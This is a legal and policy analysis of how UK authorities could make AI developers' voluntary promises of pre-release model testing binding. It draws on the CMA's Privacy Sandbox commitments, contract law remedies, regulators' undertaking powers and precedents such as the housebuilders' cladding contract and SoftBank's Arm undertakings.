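A reopened investigation was probably a bigger threat to Google than court action, since it could have ended in a finding of abuse. The CMA thought that continuing the investigation might often be a better response than going to court.

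An industry association doubted that the CMA could reopen the case if Google simply carried out the plan it had announced all along, since circumstances would not have changed. But under the commitments, Google had agreed that if concerns remained unresolved at the end of the standstill, the CMA would have reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances had changed materially. The association replied that the CMA would still have to prove the change and could not rely on a waiver. The CMA disagreed, and no court ever had to rule on the question.

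The same association wanted the CMA to impose temporary orders on Google instead, because they offered a faster route to contempt of court proceedings. This was a reasonable request, since accepting the commitments meant the CMA could no longer impose those orders unless it reopened the case. But the CMA wanted to influence the Privacy Sandbox's design rather than block the project, and an order to stop would have delayed both that work and any gain in privacy.

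### Why the CMA had to listen to third parties

Commitments can harm companies that had no part in negotiating them. In 2010 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which the CMA later replaced, began investigating agreements that stopped online travel agents from discounting hotel rooms. Booking.com, Expedia and InterContinental Hotels Group offered commitments, which the OFT accepted in January 2014. Under these commitments, hotels and travel agents could offer discounts to members of a closed group who had already made one booking at full price, but they could not advertise the size of those discounts to anyone else.

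That was a problem for Skyscanner, a price comparison site, because it could not compare prices it was not allowed to show. Skyscanner had raised this during the consultation. The OFT found the point plausible but would not investigate further unless Skyscanner supplied evidence of harm, even though nobody had yet tried the new arrangements.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Skyscanner Limited v Competition and Markets Authority* (2014) was the first judgment on a decision to accept commitments under section 31A. The tribunal held that the OFT had treated Skyscanner unfairly. It wrote that if a consultation brings up an obvious and serious objection, "it is for the authority to examine it further". The tribunal quashed the OFT's decision and sent the case back to the CMA.

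In *Skyscanner Limited v Competition and Markets Authority*, the tribunal said it would allow the CMA a large margin of judgement in cases of this kind (Mackersie, 2014). It also rejected Skyscanner's argument that the commitments unlawfully bound companies that had not signed them. The CMA may therefore accept a deal that outsiders dislike, as long as it has properly considered their objections. That requirement probably helps explain why its decision on Google's commitments runs to about 200 pages, much of it replies to respondents.

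### How the commitments ended

Google planned to remove third-party cookies within two years of its 2020 announcement, and later moved the date to the end of 2023. On 22 July 2024 it dropped the plan in favour of a Chrome prompt that would let users choose whether to keep or restrict the cookies. The CMA regarded this as another way of withdrawing them, even though users would make the choice. In September it announced that its competition concerns remained and that the commitments would need updating.

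Talks about new terms continued into 2025. On 11 April the CMA asked Google about its plans, and on 16 April Google replied that it did not plan to introduce the prompt. Google made this public on 22 April and asked the CMA on 7 May to release it from the commitments.

In June the CMA consulted on releasing Google from the commitments. All fifteen respondents, including publishers, advertising technology companies and trade associations, opposed this. They mainly worried that Google might change its mind again. Several pointed out that Google had announced only a current decision, with no promise about the future. One advertising technology company understood that Google had rejected the CMA's attempt to agree updated commitments, and warned that a release would look like capitulation. The CMA replied that any new terms would have related to the prompt, which Google had now abandoned.

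On 17 October 2025, the CMA released Google from the commitments more than two years early (CMA, 2025). It reasoned that all its concerns had depended on Google's plan to remove the cookies. The legal test was whether those concerns still arose, and the CMA did not have to show that they could never return. Keeping the commitments would have burdened Google, the CMA and other companies without any material benefit. Google announced the same day that it was retiring several of the main Privacy Sandbox tools.

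One publisher had suggested setting thresholds that would bring the commitments back if Google changed its plans. The CMA answered that it had no legal means to do this. It would instead have to consider a new investigation under the Competition Act, or use its newer powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

The respondents had good reason to be uneasy about relying on Google's word. The CMA noted that it can fine a company for giving it false or misleading information, but Google could truthfully say it has no plans to do something and later change its mind. Google's rivals went back to depending on its stated intentions, much as AISI depends on those of AI developers, although the CMA can still open a new case.

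### Did the oversight work?

The standstill almost certainly never began. It would have started only when Google notified the CMA that it intended to remove third-party cookies, and the CMA's public timeline of the case, *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, records no such notice. Google did plan to turn the cookies off for 1% of Chrome users from early 2024, but the CMA explained that this was for testing and that full removal was still subject to the standstill. In 2021, an industry association asked what would happen if Google never gave notice. The CMA thought this unlikely, and said that the commitments would be "devoid of purpose" if Google abandoned the removal.

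The trustee, ING Bank, found little to report. Its first report, in May 2022, raised no reportable concerns, and the CMA recorded that the trustee had told it of no breaches in the last quarter of 2024. This is only mildly reassuring, because the promises on personal data did not yet apply and the trustee therefore had less to check than its full remit. The first report also came four months before the CMA approved a technical expert, the consultancy S-RM, to help the bank understand Google's data flows.

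The CMA believes that its oversight worked. In its view, the commitments gave other companies a say in the Privacy Sandbox and kept Google from developing it to favour its own advertising services while Google still planned to remove or restrict the cookies. The timing gives this some support, since Google dropped the prompt seven months after the CMA publicly objected to it. Testing by other companies also suggested that the rivals had been right to worry. The CMA concluded from the tests that publishers would earn materially less with the new tools, as they then stood, than with third-party cookies, which would have made removing the cookies hard to defend.

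But Google may have dropped the plan for its own reasons. Few websites had taken up the tools, with under 20% adopting one of the main ones. Google was also fighting a US case that could have forced it to sell Chrome. The commitments were meant to make the replacement for the cookies fair, not to save the cookies, and in the end there was no replacement. Some companies had put a lot of work into the process, and one complained to the CMA that taking part had sometimes been very expensive.

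It is therefore hard to credit the commitments with preventing the harm, but they are better evidence that an authority can supervise a product while a company is still designing it. For more than three years, a large American company reported to a British authority on unfinished technology and worked with it on tests. The case provides almost no evidence about what happens when a company is determined to go ahead, because the standstill never ran and no court had to enforce the terms.

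### What carries over to AI testing

Several parts of the arrangement would suit frontier AI. Developers and governments don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do, just as the CMA didn't know what the Privacy Sandbox would look like. A purpose, a set of criteria and a way of settling disagreements about tests would handle that uncertainty better than a fixed list of technical requirements. The memoranda with AI developers have none of these. Binding the whole corporate group would also solve the problem of a memorandum that names only "OpenAI". An authority negotiating such terms would be wise to consult rival developers and safety researchers properly, because if it ignored a serious objection, the deal could end up in court, as the hotel commitments did.

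The standstill is harder to copy. Google announced one large change years ahead, so the CMA had plenty of time to prepare. AI developers release models far more often, and Anthropic launched at least two in September 2026 alone. A wait of 60 to 120 days before each release would be a much heavier burden on them than it was on Google, which never had to wait. A court order would also be a poor remedy once a dangerous open-weight model was public.

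The CMA also had help that AISI might not get. Publishers and advertising companies understood the technology and stood to lose money if Google misbehaved, so they had good reason to complain. The people a dangerous model might harm are mostly members of the public, who would not know that a developer had skipped a test.

The biggest difference is how the case began. The CMA suspected Google of breaking an existing law, and it could investigate whether or not Google cooperated. Google got the CMA to stop investigating by offering commitments. AISI has no investigation to offer to stop, because a developer that bypasses it breaks no UK law.

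## Could the existing promises be made binding without a new law?

Ministers could make a developer's promises legally binding without going to Parliament, but only if the developer agreed. The existing memoranda are not contracts, but a developer could sign a new contract. The English courts would enforce it, though they might struggle to find a suitable remedy when a company skipped a test. Several UK regulators can also settle cases by accepting promises from companies. But they can do so only on certain legal grounds, usually a suspected breach of the law, and refusing to show AISI a model isn't one of them.

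### Why the memoranda are not contracts

Under English law, a contract needs terms that are certain enough for a court to apply, and the parties must intend it to be legally binding. Each side must also give consideration, meaning something in return for the other's promise. But if a company makes its promise in a deed, a type of formal document, the promise binds the company even if it receives nothing in return.

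The memoranda most obviously fail on intention, because of their disclaimers. OpenAI's announcement describes its terms as "non-binding commitments to explore". Courts have respected this kind of wording for a century. In Rose & Frank v Crompton (1925), a British paper manufacturer and its American distributor had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that it was not legally binding. But the court treated the individual orders the manufacturer had accepted under it as binding contracts. By the same reasoning, a confidentiality agreement under which a developer gives AISI a model may well be binding. But it would only control what AISI did with that model, and would not oblige the developer to provide the next one.

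Most of the safety clauses would be too vague to enforce even without the disclaimers. In Walford v Miles (1992), the House of Lords held that an agreement to negotiate is too uncertain to enforce. OpenAI's promise of a collaboration that "may include" exploring joint research is no firmer. Google's promise of "priority technical access" has a better chance, since judges try to find a workable meaning in commercial agreements. A judge might decide that Google had to provide access similar to what AISI had received in the past, but would have no basis for deciding how many days before a launch AISI should get it.

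It is also unclear what the government gave in return. Its memorandum with Google DeepMind "does not create any financial commitments". Courts don't ask whether a bargain is fair, so a definite promise from AISI to share its test results would probably have been enough, but the memorandum does not contain one.

The government might argue instead that it had relied on the promises, for example by hiring staff to test the models. English law sometimes stops people from going back on a promise that others have relied on, but this rule generally works as a defence and does not give anyone a right to sue. A court would also ask why the government had relied on a document that said it was not binding.

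### A new deed with the Crown

A fresh deed could solve all of these problems. The Crown, which is the legal name for the state, can make contracts without an Act of Parliament for each one, as it does whenever a department rents an office. AISI has no separate legal identity, so a minister would have to sign. Google's memorandum names the technology secretary "acting on behalf of the Crown" as a party. The same wording would be sensible in a deed because the Crown continues to exist when a department disappears, as the technology secretary's department has since the memorandum was signed.

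The formalities are simple. The document has to make clear that it is a deed, and the company has to sign it properly. A foreign company can sign through anyone authorised to act for it under its home country's law. The government would then have 12 years to sue over a breach, compared with six under an ordinary contract.

However, a promise given for nothing is harder to enforce, even in a deed. Courts will award damages for breaking one, but they generally won't order the company to do what it promised. Damages are likely to be the least useful remedy for a missed test, so the government should give something in return, even if it is small. In Mountford v Scott (1975), the Court of Appeal made a homeowner go through with a sale because he had granted the buyer an option for £1. AISI could offer more than that, such as confidential test results and advice on fixing weaknesses. Ministers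 couldn't offer a guarantee against future legislation, because they can't bind Parliament.

The government has used a contract in a similar way before, when it got housebuilders to promise to repair unsafe blocks of flats.

### What could a court do about a missed test?

Suppose a developer promises by deed to give AISI every new frontier model 28 days before release, and then launches one that AISI has never seen.

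The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which cover the loss to the party suing. The court would probably award the government a token sum, because its loss would be close to zero, and AISI might have saved money by not running the test. If criminals later used the model to rob a bank, the bank would bear the loss, and it would be hard to prove that a test would have prevented the robbery.

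The one promising exception is Attorney General v Blake (2000), in which the Crown also had a broken promise and no measurable loss. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had promised in 1944 not to publish official information, but published a memoir in 1990. The House of Lords let the Crown claim about £90,000 that the publisher still owed him. The government could ask for a developer's profits from an early launch on the same basis. But judges have treated Blake's case as exceptional, and it would be hard to work out how much of a model's revenue came from skipping a test.

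The deed could avoid this problem by fixing in advance a sum the company must pay, say £20 million for each model it releases without a test. English courts refuse to enforce such a clause if they consider it a penalty. They used to ask mainly whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss, which would have made the clause hard to enforce for a government that had lost nothing. In Cavendish v Makdessi (2015), the Supreme Court replaced that test with a narrower one, under which a clause is a penalty only if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other side has in the promise being kept.

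A car park case that the court decided at the same time is closer to AISI's position. Barry Beavis had overstayed the two-hour limit in a free car park by almost an hour, and ParkingEye, the company that ran it, charged him £85. ParkingEye lost no money from his overstay, but the court upheld the charge because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for other shoppers. The government's interest in finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon is surely at least as strong.

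The Supreme Court also said that when well-advised parties with similar bargaining power negotiate a contract, judges should generally assume they know what is proportionate. A frontier developer can afford good lawyers, so a court would probably uphold the £20 million sum. Courts would be more likely to reject a clause that charged the same amount for a late form as for a secret launch than one that charged more for more serious breaches. But £20 million might not worry a company with billions in revenue, and a developer would be more likely to challenge a higher figure.

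The penalty rule applies only to payments for breaking a contract, so drafters sometimes avoid it by making payment one of two permitted options. A developer might agree either to wait 28 days or to pay a fee. This would be a mistake for AI testing, because a rich company could pay the fee and skip the test without breaking its promise.

A court order would be more useful to AISI than money. The court could order the developer to hand over the model (specific performance) or stop the launch (an injunction). Both orders are discretionary, and judges grant them only when damages would be inadequate. That condition should be easy to meet here, for the same reason that damages would be so small.

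Judges also dislike orders that they would have to keep supervising. In Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open for the rest of its lease, partly because the two sides could have kept returning to court to argue about how the shop was run. An order to "collaborate" with AISI would raise the same difficulty, but a judge could easily tell whether a company had obeyed an order to provide access to one model by a certain date. Courts are also more willing to enforce a promise not to do something, so the deed should say that the developer will not release a model until AISI has had it for 28 days.

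The government would have to act before the launch, perhaps with only a few days' notice, so it would need a temporary injunction before trial. Courts normally require the applicant to promise to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be unjustified. Public authorities can usually avoid this when they are enforcing the law. But in Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry (1974), the House of Lords indicated that the Crown should ordinarily be treated like anyone else when it is enforcing its own contract. Delaying a major model by a month could cost a developer a huge amount, and the Treasury might not want to risk having to pay it. A regulator with statutory powers would be in a better position because it could usually avoid making the promise.

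### Which court, and which company?

The deed should say that English law applies and that the English courts will hear any dispute. The courts almost always respect such a choice when businesses agree to it. The developer should also appoint someone in England to receive legal papers, as Google did in its commitments to the CMA.

Even if the government won in London, it might have to enforce the judgment in the United States. If the developer had money or property in the UK, the court could seize it, and a company that defied an injunction would be in contempt of court. If the developer had no UK assets, the government would need help from an American court. California and many other states have laws for recognising foreign judgments for money, but they exclude fines and other penalties. A sum that a developer owes under a contract should therefore be easier to enforce than a regulator's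 fine. The same laws don't cover orders to hand over a model or delay a launch, so those would be harder to enforce.

It also matters which company signs. English law treats each company in a group as a separate person, so a promise from a developer's London subsidiary binds only that subsidiary, which may not control the model or decide when to release it. If the parent company in California ignored the promise, the government could sue only the subsidiary, which might have few assets. The company that controls the model therefore has to sign, and so should its ultimate parent. Google's commitments to the CMA bound Alphabet, but its memorandum with the government does not name Alphabet. For a deed, the government would also want evidence that whoever signed had authority to bind the company.

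### Regulators that can already accept promises

A regulator might be able to avoid some of these problems because it has its own legal powers. The table shows the main candidates. Some have no formal power to accept undertakings, but they can still accept informal promises and use their other powers if a company breaks one.

| Authority | Legal basis | Trigger | Is refusing AISI a model enough? |
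|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, competition law | Competition Act 1998, section 31A | Suspected anti-competitive agreement or abuse of a dominant position | No |
| CMA, market investigations | Enterprise Act 2002, sections 154 and 159 | Something about a market appears to harm competition | No |
| CMA, digital markets | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, section 36 | Suspected breach of a requirement the CMA has imposed on a powerful company | No |
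| CMA and others, consumer law | The same Act, section 163 | Suspected breach of consumer law that harms consumers as a group | No, but a false claim might be |
| Information Commissioner | Informal undertakings, backed by section 149 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | Suspected breach of data protection law | No |
| Ofcom | Informal promises, backed by the Online Safety Act 2023 | Suspected breach of online safety duties | No |
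| Ministers | National Security and Investment Act 2021, section 26, which provides for orders | Someone gains control of a company or asset, which creates a security risk | No |

Competition law is a poor fit because AISI neither competes with developers nor buys from them in the ordinary way. Withholding a model from AISI may endanger the public without affecting competition. The CMA might have a case if several developers secretly agreed to stop submitting models, because rivals are not supposed to agree to compete less on safety. But its concern would be the agreement, so each developer could promise to decide independently in future and still choose not to submit anything.

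In a market investigation, the CMA can study a whole market, such as AI assistants, and accept undertakings from the companies in it, even if none of them has broken the law. The undertakings still have to address harm to competition. They might make it easier for customers to switch between assistants, but a model's ability to help a hacker isn't a competition problem.

The digital markets regime is for the largest technology companies. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can designate a company (which the Act calls an "undertaking") for a digital activity linked to the UK. The company must be strategically important in that activity and have "substantial and entrenched market power" there. It must also have turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA can then impose requirements on the company, and accept commitments from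 it when investigating a suspected breach. When the CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, it left out the Gemini assistant. Even if it designated an AI developer, its requirements would have to promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It could perhaps make the developer tell users whether anyone had tested a model, but it probably could not force the developer to submit the model to AISI.

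The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has come closer to checking an AI product before launch. Companies must assess the privacy risks before they use personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk. In October 2023 the Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over whether it had properly assessed these risks for its My AI chatbot. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024. The case shows that a regulator can get a company to redo a risk assessment, but this assessment was about personal data, and a model that handles personal data safely could still be very good at writing malware.

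Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires services within its scope to assess the risk from illegal content before they make a significant change. If a chatbot falls within the Act, adding a new model might count as a significant change. But the company does the assessment itself, the assessment covers harm to users from illegal content, and the developer has no duty to give AISI the model.

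Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act to examine deals that might threaten national security, such as a foreign company buying a British AI business, and can impose conditions by order when they approve one. They could not use this power just because a developer refused to share its model, since a refusal is not a deal. If the developer later tried to buy a British company, ministers could consider making access to models a condition of approval, but only if this was a proportionate way to deal with a risk from that purchase.

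### Could a false safety claim break consumer law?

Consumer law is the strongest candidate. Since April 2025, the 2024 Act has prohibited companies from giving consumers false or misleading information if it is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This includes decisions about whether to buy or keep a product. The law also covers foreign companies that direct their activities to UK consumers, including developers based in California.

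There would be a strong case against a developer that advertised a £20-a-month chatbot as "tested by the UK government before launch" when AISI had never seen it. The claim would be false, and a worried parent might choose the chatbot because of it. A court could make the developer produce evidence for the claim, and could treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence was inadequate. The CMA could also fine the developer directly under the 2024 Act, by up to £300,000 or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher.

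Real cases would probably be weaker. Developers tend to describe their safety testing in long technical reports that few customers read, so the CMA would struggle to show that a false statement in one had affected anyone's decision. The Act also protects only people acting mainly outside their work. Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in the United States, so British consumers could not buy it at first. Developers may restrict their most dangerous models in this way, and consumer law would then be least useful for the models whose testing matters most.

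The bigger problem is that a developer can refuse a test without lying about it. The CMA could argue that silence is also misleading, because the Act covers leaving out information that an average consumer needs. But it would have to show that consumers need to know about AISI's tests to make an informed choice, even though many have never heard of AISI.

The CMA could also try the rule on professional diligence, which requires companies to meet the standard of care that consumers can reasonably expect, judged by honest market practice or good faith in their field. If every leading developer routinely submitted its models to AISI for testing, skipping that step might fall below the standard. But after the events of September 2026, the CMA would find it hard to argue that this was settled practice. It would again have to show an effect on consumers' decisions.

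Even if the CMA won, it might not secure any testing. Under section 163, an enforcer can accept an undertaking not to continue or repeat the misleading practice, and the developer could comply by deleting the claim from its website. The enforcer can ask for extra measures if they are just, reasonable and proportionate, and it might persuade the developer to have an independent body check future claims about testing. If the developer broke its undertaking without a reasonable excuse, a court could fine it up to £150,000 or 5% of its turnover, whichever was higher, with further fines for each day the breach continued. But the enforcer could not go to court merely because the developer had failed to provide information about the extra measures. This would be a serious gap, because much of the value of an agreement about testing lies in what the company discloses.

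AISI could not easily run this process itself. The Act lists the bodies that can accept such undertakings, including the CMA, the Information Commissioner, Ofcom and the Secretary of State, though each can act only on certain laws. Ministers can add another public body only if protecting consumers is one of its purposes, and AISI's main purpose is to research and test AI.

### Does the Act still cover broken codes of conduct?

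The 2024 Act replaced 2008 regulations that treated breaking a firm commitment in a code of conduct as misleading. The rule survives in a slightly different form, and Business Companion, a guidance site for traders, lists it among the four types of misleading action. It applies when a company claims to follow a code but breaks one of its requirements. The requirement must leave the company no discretion, and compliance must be verifiable. As with other misleading actions, the breach must also be likely to affect consumers' decisions. Unlike the other three types, breaking a code is not a criminal offence, but the CMA can still fine the company.

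The Act defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules for "traders who choose to be bound by it". The Seoul pledges might qualify, since companies chose to sign a common set of rules. The memoranda are less likely to qualify, because their signatories chose not to be bound. Even if the Seoul pledges qualify, most of them leave companies too much discretion, and the one firm pledge, to publish a safety framework, would not help AISI get a model.

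Developers could write a better code without any new law. If they promised to give AISI every frontier model 28 days before release, and told their customers that they followed the code, breaking the promise could expose them to a large fine under existing law. However, they could avoid this risk by leaving the code or no longer mentioning it to customers.

### Is there anything for a regulator to settle?

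The trouble with using existing regulators can be set out as a short argument:

1. Regulators accept undertakings in place of enforcing a legal duty.
2. No UK law makes developers let AISI test their models before release.
3. Therefore, when a developer refuses a test, regulators have nothing to settle.

The first premise is slightly too narrow. Regulators accept undertakings in place of using a power, and that power doesn't always depend on someone having broken a duty. The CMA, for example, can accept undertakings after a market investigation because it could otherwise impose an order. But the idea still fails, because no regulator has the power to order a developer to give AISI a model.

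The second premise is right, though some UK laws come close to contradicting it. Software that diagnoses disease may need a formal assessment before it goes on sale. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires manufacturers to arrange any testing needed to make sure that equipment for use at work is safe, although software on its own probably doesn't count as equipment. Testing before sale is therefore not unusual, but these laws don't fill the gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified on access to general-purpose models.

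The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could change this, though it would be a new law. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore using the bill to protect essential services from AI risks. The government tabled an amendment a week later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. If an energy company used a model, for example, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of understanding AI-related cyber incidents and preventing more of them. It adds that secondary legislation and a consultation would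 follow, so even on Smith's reading developers would not face detailed duties straight away.

A regulator could try to use an unrelated case to make a promise binding. For instance, if the CMA were investigating a developer's subscription terms, it might offer to drop the case in return for access to models. This would almost certainly be unlawful, because public bodies must use their powers for the purposes Parliament intended.

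So the argument rules out relying on the regulators, but it doesn't rule out a contract. A developer could sign a deed with the Crown even if there were no dispute to settle and no law requiring it to submit its models. But the government would have a weaker bargaining position without that legal duty. Ministers would have no investigation to drop, so they would have to offer the developer something else it wanted, and the developer could refuse.

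## How have other voluntary promises to UK authorities been made binding?

The closest British precedent concerns unsafe blocks of flats. In 2022, 49 housebuilders made a non-binding pledge to repair them. The government then turned the pledge into a contract, which 53 companies have signed. They had a strong reason to sign, because ministers could stop them from building new homes if they refused.

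SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, made binding promises about jobs when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, although no rule required it to. Apple and Google made promises about their app stores in 2026, knowing that the Competition and Markets Authority could otherwise impose rules on them, but those promises are not legally binding.

### How the housebuilders' pledge became a contract

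In June 2017, a fire spread through the outer cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Thousands of other blocks turned out to have dangerous cladding or other serious fire risks, and many flat owners faced large bills for defects they had not caused. From April 2022, property developers began signing a public pledge to fix the buildings they were responsible for.

On 30 January 2023 the government wrote to large developers, asking them to sign a contract by 13 March. The contract makes the pledge legally binding, according to the government's guidance, *Developer remediation contract*. It requires developers to deal with life-critical fire-safety defects in buildings in England at least 11 metres high that they built or refurbished in the 30 years to 4 April 2022. They must also keep residents informed and repay taxpayers for government-funded repairs.

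Thirty-nine companies met the deadline and five more signed the following week, according to The Construction Index's *Galliard and Emerson sign Gove's remediation contract*. By 5 April, only Abbey Developments, Avant Homes, Dandara and Rydon Homes had not signed, and all four groups have signed since. In *Developer Remedial Contracts and the Responsible Actors Scheme*, the law firm CMS counted 49 signatories by the end of June, and the government counted 53 in May 2025.

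Forty-nine companies made the pledge and 49 had signed the contract by June 2023, but the two groups were different. Four of the companies that made the pledge had no buildings covered by the contract, so they didn't have to sign. At least eight of the 53 companies must therefore have accepted a binding contract without first making the pledge.

### The threat to stop them building

The day after the deadline, a minister told Parliament that some of the companies yet to sign had asked reasonable questions about payments, while others had "simply not got themselves organised" (Hansard, 2023). The government published a list of those that had not signed. It also announced that it would use the Building Safety Act 2022 against developers that refused (*Developers sign Gove's building safety contract*, 2023). Parliament had passed that Act in April 2022, the month the first developers made the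 pledge.

The government did this through the Responsible Actors Scheme. Eligible developers must sign the contract to join and keep to its terms to stay in. A company that refuses to join, or that the government expels for breaking the scheme's conditions, cannot carry out major development in England. It also can't get building control sign-off, the official confirmation that a building meets the regulations, for anything it is already building. The *Developer remediation contract resident factsheet* says such companies will not be allowed "to build the homes of the future" until they agree to fix past problems. Most housebuilders would lose their main source of income under such a ban.

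Ministers signed the regulations on 3 July 2023 and launched the scheme on 21 July, by which time at least 49 companies had signed the contract. The threat of a ban therefore secured most of the signatures before the ban existed. Developers had good reason to believe the threat, because the Act was already law and ministers needed only to make regulations under it.

The scheme also gives the government a better remedy for a breach than contract law alone. The government could sue a developer that failed to make repairs, but a court might be reluctant to supervise years of building work. A developer would probably fear expulsion from the scheme more than a court case, and the government would not have to prove a financial loss to expel it.

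### Slow repairs

The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, reported in November 2024 on the government's five repair programmes, including the one for developers. In its announcement, *Government should publish a target date for ending cladding remediation*, the office criticised the lack of an end date and called for more openness about progress. It estimated the total cost at £16.6 billion and warned that the government might struggle to keep the taxpayer's share to £5.1 billion. Most leaseholders no longer had to pay for the work, but residents were still suffering "significant emotional and financial distress". Birch's *The scale of the cladding crisis* highlights the auditors' warning that repairs might not finish until 2037, 20 years after the fire.

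The housing ministry, MHCLG, agreed in its *Response to NAO report on cladding remediation* (2024) that progress had been "far too slow". Developers then signed up to a joint plan with the government to start or complete work on 80% of their buildings by the end of July 2026, and on all of them by the end of July 2027. The government's *Guidance for responsible entities* calls these "stretch targets".

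Developers almost certainly missed the first target by a wide margin. MHCLG's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026) shows in its July 2026 figures that they had accepted responsibility for 2,621 buildings. They had started or completed work on 1,264 of these (48%) and completed it on 596 (23%). Developers supplied the data at the end of April, so they had three more months to reach the target. But reaching 80% across the whole group would have meant starting work on over 800 more buildings, and the number with work started or completed had risen by only 179 in the previous six months.

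The Cladding Safety Scheme, which the government funds and which launched fully in the same month as the Responsible Actors Scheme, had made less progress. Work had started or finished on 28% of its eligible buildings, and was complete on 9%. The comparison is rough because that scheme is still taking on new buildings, but it suggests that repairs are slow whoever pays for them, and that the contract is not to blame for all of the delay.

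The contract has been more successful at establishing who pays. MHCLG expects about £0.7 billion in refunds from developers, on top of the repairs they carry out themselves. But ministers evidently don't think the existing arrangements are enough. In November 2026 a committee of MPs was examining another bill, which aims to speed up the removal of dangerous cladding (Apps, *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*, 2026).

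### Why the Takeover Code has binding promises

SoftBank's promises were binding because of the Takeover Code, the rules for buying public companies in the UK. The Takeover Panel, which writes and enforces the Code, tightened it after two controversial bids by American companies.

In 2010 the food company Kraft bought the chocolate maker Cadbury. During the bid, Kraft said it believed it could keep open a factory near Bristol that Cadbury had planned to close. Within days of winning control, it announced that the factory would close. The Takeover Panel publicly criticised Kraft, and in 2011 it changed the Takeover Code so that companies generally had to keep to their stated plans for a year unless circumstances changed materially.

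A year is a short time for a factory or research laboratory, and the Code still had no special procedure for making a firmer promise. This became a problem in 2014, when the drug company Pfizer tried to buy its rival AstraZeneca. Pfizer made what Fortune (2016) called a "rather woolly statement" about its long-term commitment to the UK, and claimed it was legally binding. Its chief executive then admitted to MPs that there would be job cuts. Pfizer later dropped the bid.

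Since January 2015, the Takeover Code has distinguished post-offer undertakings, which a company must carry out, from post-offer intention statements, which describe plans the company can change if its circumstances change. Undertakings are optional, and SoftBank was the first bidder to give one, according to City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May*.

### What SoftBank promised, and what happened afterwards

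SoftBank announced its £24 billion bid for Arm on 18 July 2016. It undertook to at least double the number of Arm's UK employees within five years, increase the number outside the UK, and keep the company's headquarters in Cambridge for the same period (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). It also promised to keep the balance of technical and non-technical staff in line with Arm's past, so it could not meet the target by hiring only salespeople. Conventus Law (2016) noted that the undertakings were unconditional.

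The government had no equivalent of the housebuilding ban to use against SoftBank. But SoftBank announced its bid less than a month after the UK voted to leave the European Union, when foreign takeovers were a sensitive subject. A week before the announcement, Theresa May, who was about to become prime minister, had criticised the Cadbury and AstraZeneca bids in a speech. SoftBank wanted to buy one of Britain's most successful technology companies without a political fight, and binding promises were an easy way to reassure ministers. The law firm HSF Kramer (2017), which advised the Panel on these undertakings, saw them as a way for bidders to deal with political uncertainty, but expected them to remain rare.

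The promises were easy to check, and there was little to dispute except how to count employees. The companies published Arm's employee numbers as of 5 September 2016, which City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs* reported as 4,401 staff, more than 1,700 of them in the UK. SoftBank had to send written reports to the Panel, and the accountancy firm Grant Thornton monitored compliance as an independent supervisor. If SoftBank had broken an undertaking, the Panel could have asked a court to enforce it under the Companies Act 2006.

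The undertakings ended in September 2021. SoftBank seems to have met its main target, since press reports early the next year put Arm's UK workforce at about 3,500. In March 2022, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, with many of the losses in the UK. Its planned sale to the American chip company Nvidia had just collapsed, which may explain the timing better than the end of the undertakings does. By then, the Panel no longer had any promise to enforce. Arm kept its headquarters in Cambridge but listed its shares in New York instead of London in 2023, a choice the undertakings had not covered.

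### Apple's and Google's app store promises

The CMA calls Apple and Google's app store promises "commitments", but they lack the legal force of the commitments Google gave about cookies. In October 2025, the CMA designated both companies under the digital markets regime for their mobile platforms. This let it impose formal rules called conduct requirements. In February 2026, it announced that the companies had offered to change some practices voluntarily, and warned that it would "move swiftly" to formal requirements if they did not make the changes.

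Both companies promised to review and rank apps fairly, and not to misuse data about the apps in their stores. Apple also promised to consider requests from app makers that want their products to work with more of the iPhone's features. The final promises took effect on 1 April.

Many voluntary promises to UK authorities are hard to measure. Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) sets some time limits, but in cautious terms. Apple promises only to "seek to" decide on 90% of submitted apps within 24 hours, and will give about a week's notice of major changes to app search. It can also refuse a request for access to iPhone features if the request doesn't fit its "platform priorities", which it keeps confidential.

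The 2024 Act allows the CMA to accept binding commitments from designated companies, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. But it can do so only to settle certain formal investigations, and it had not opened one. The Coalition for App Fairness, which represents more than 80 companies, objected that the CMA was using "commitments", a word with an established legal meaning, for promises it could not enforce. Businesses that lost money because Apple or Google broke these promises would also be unable to sue, although they could sue if either company broke a conduct requirement.

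Most of the 53 responses to the CMA's consultation opposed the plan, but some were more favourable. The consumer group Which? accepted that the CMA had reasonable grounds to consider voluntary promises. In their *Response to the CMA's Call for Evidence on Proposed Commitments* (2026), academics from the SCiDA Project broadly supported such promises as a quick first step, but wanted the CMA to explain their legal basis and specify what would trigger formal action.

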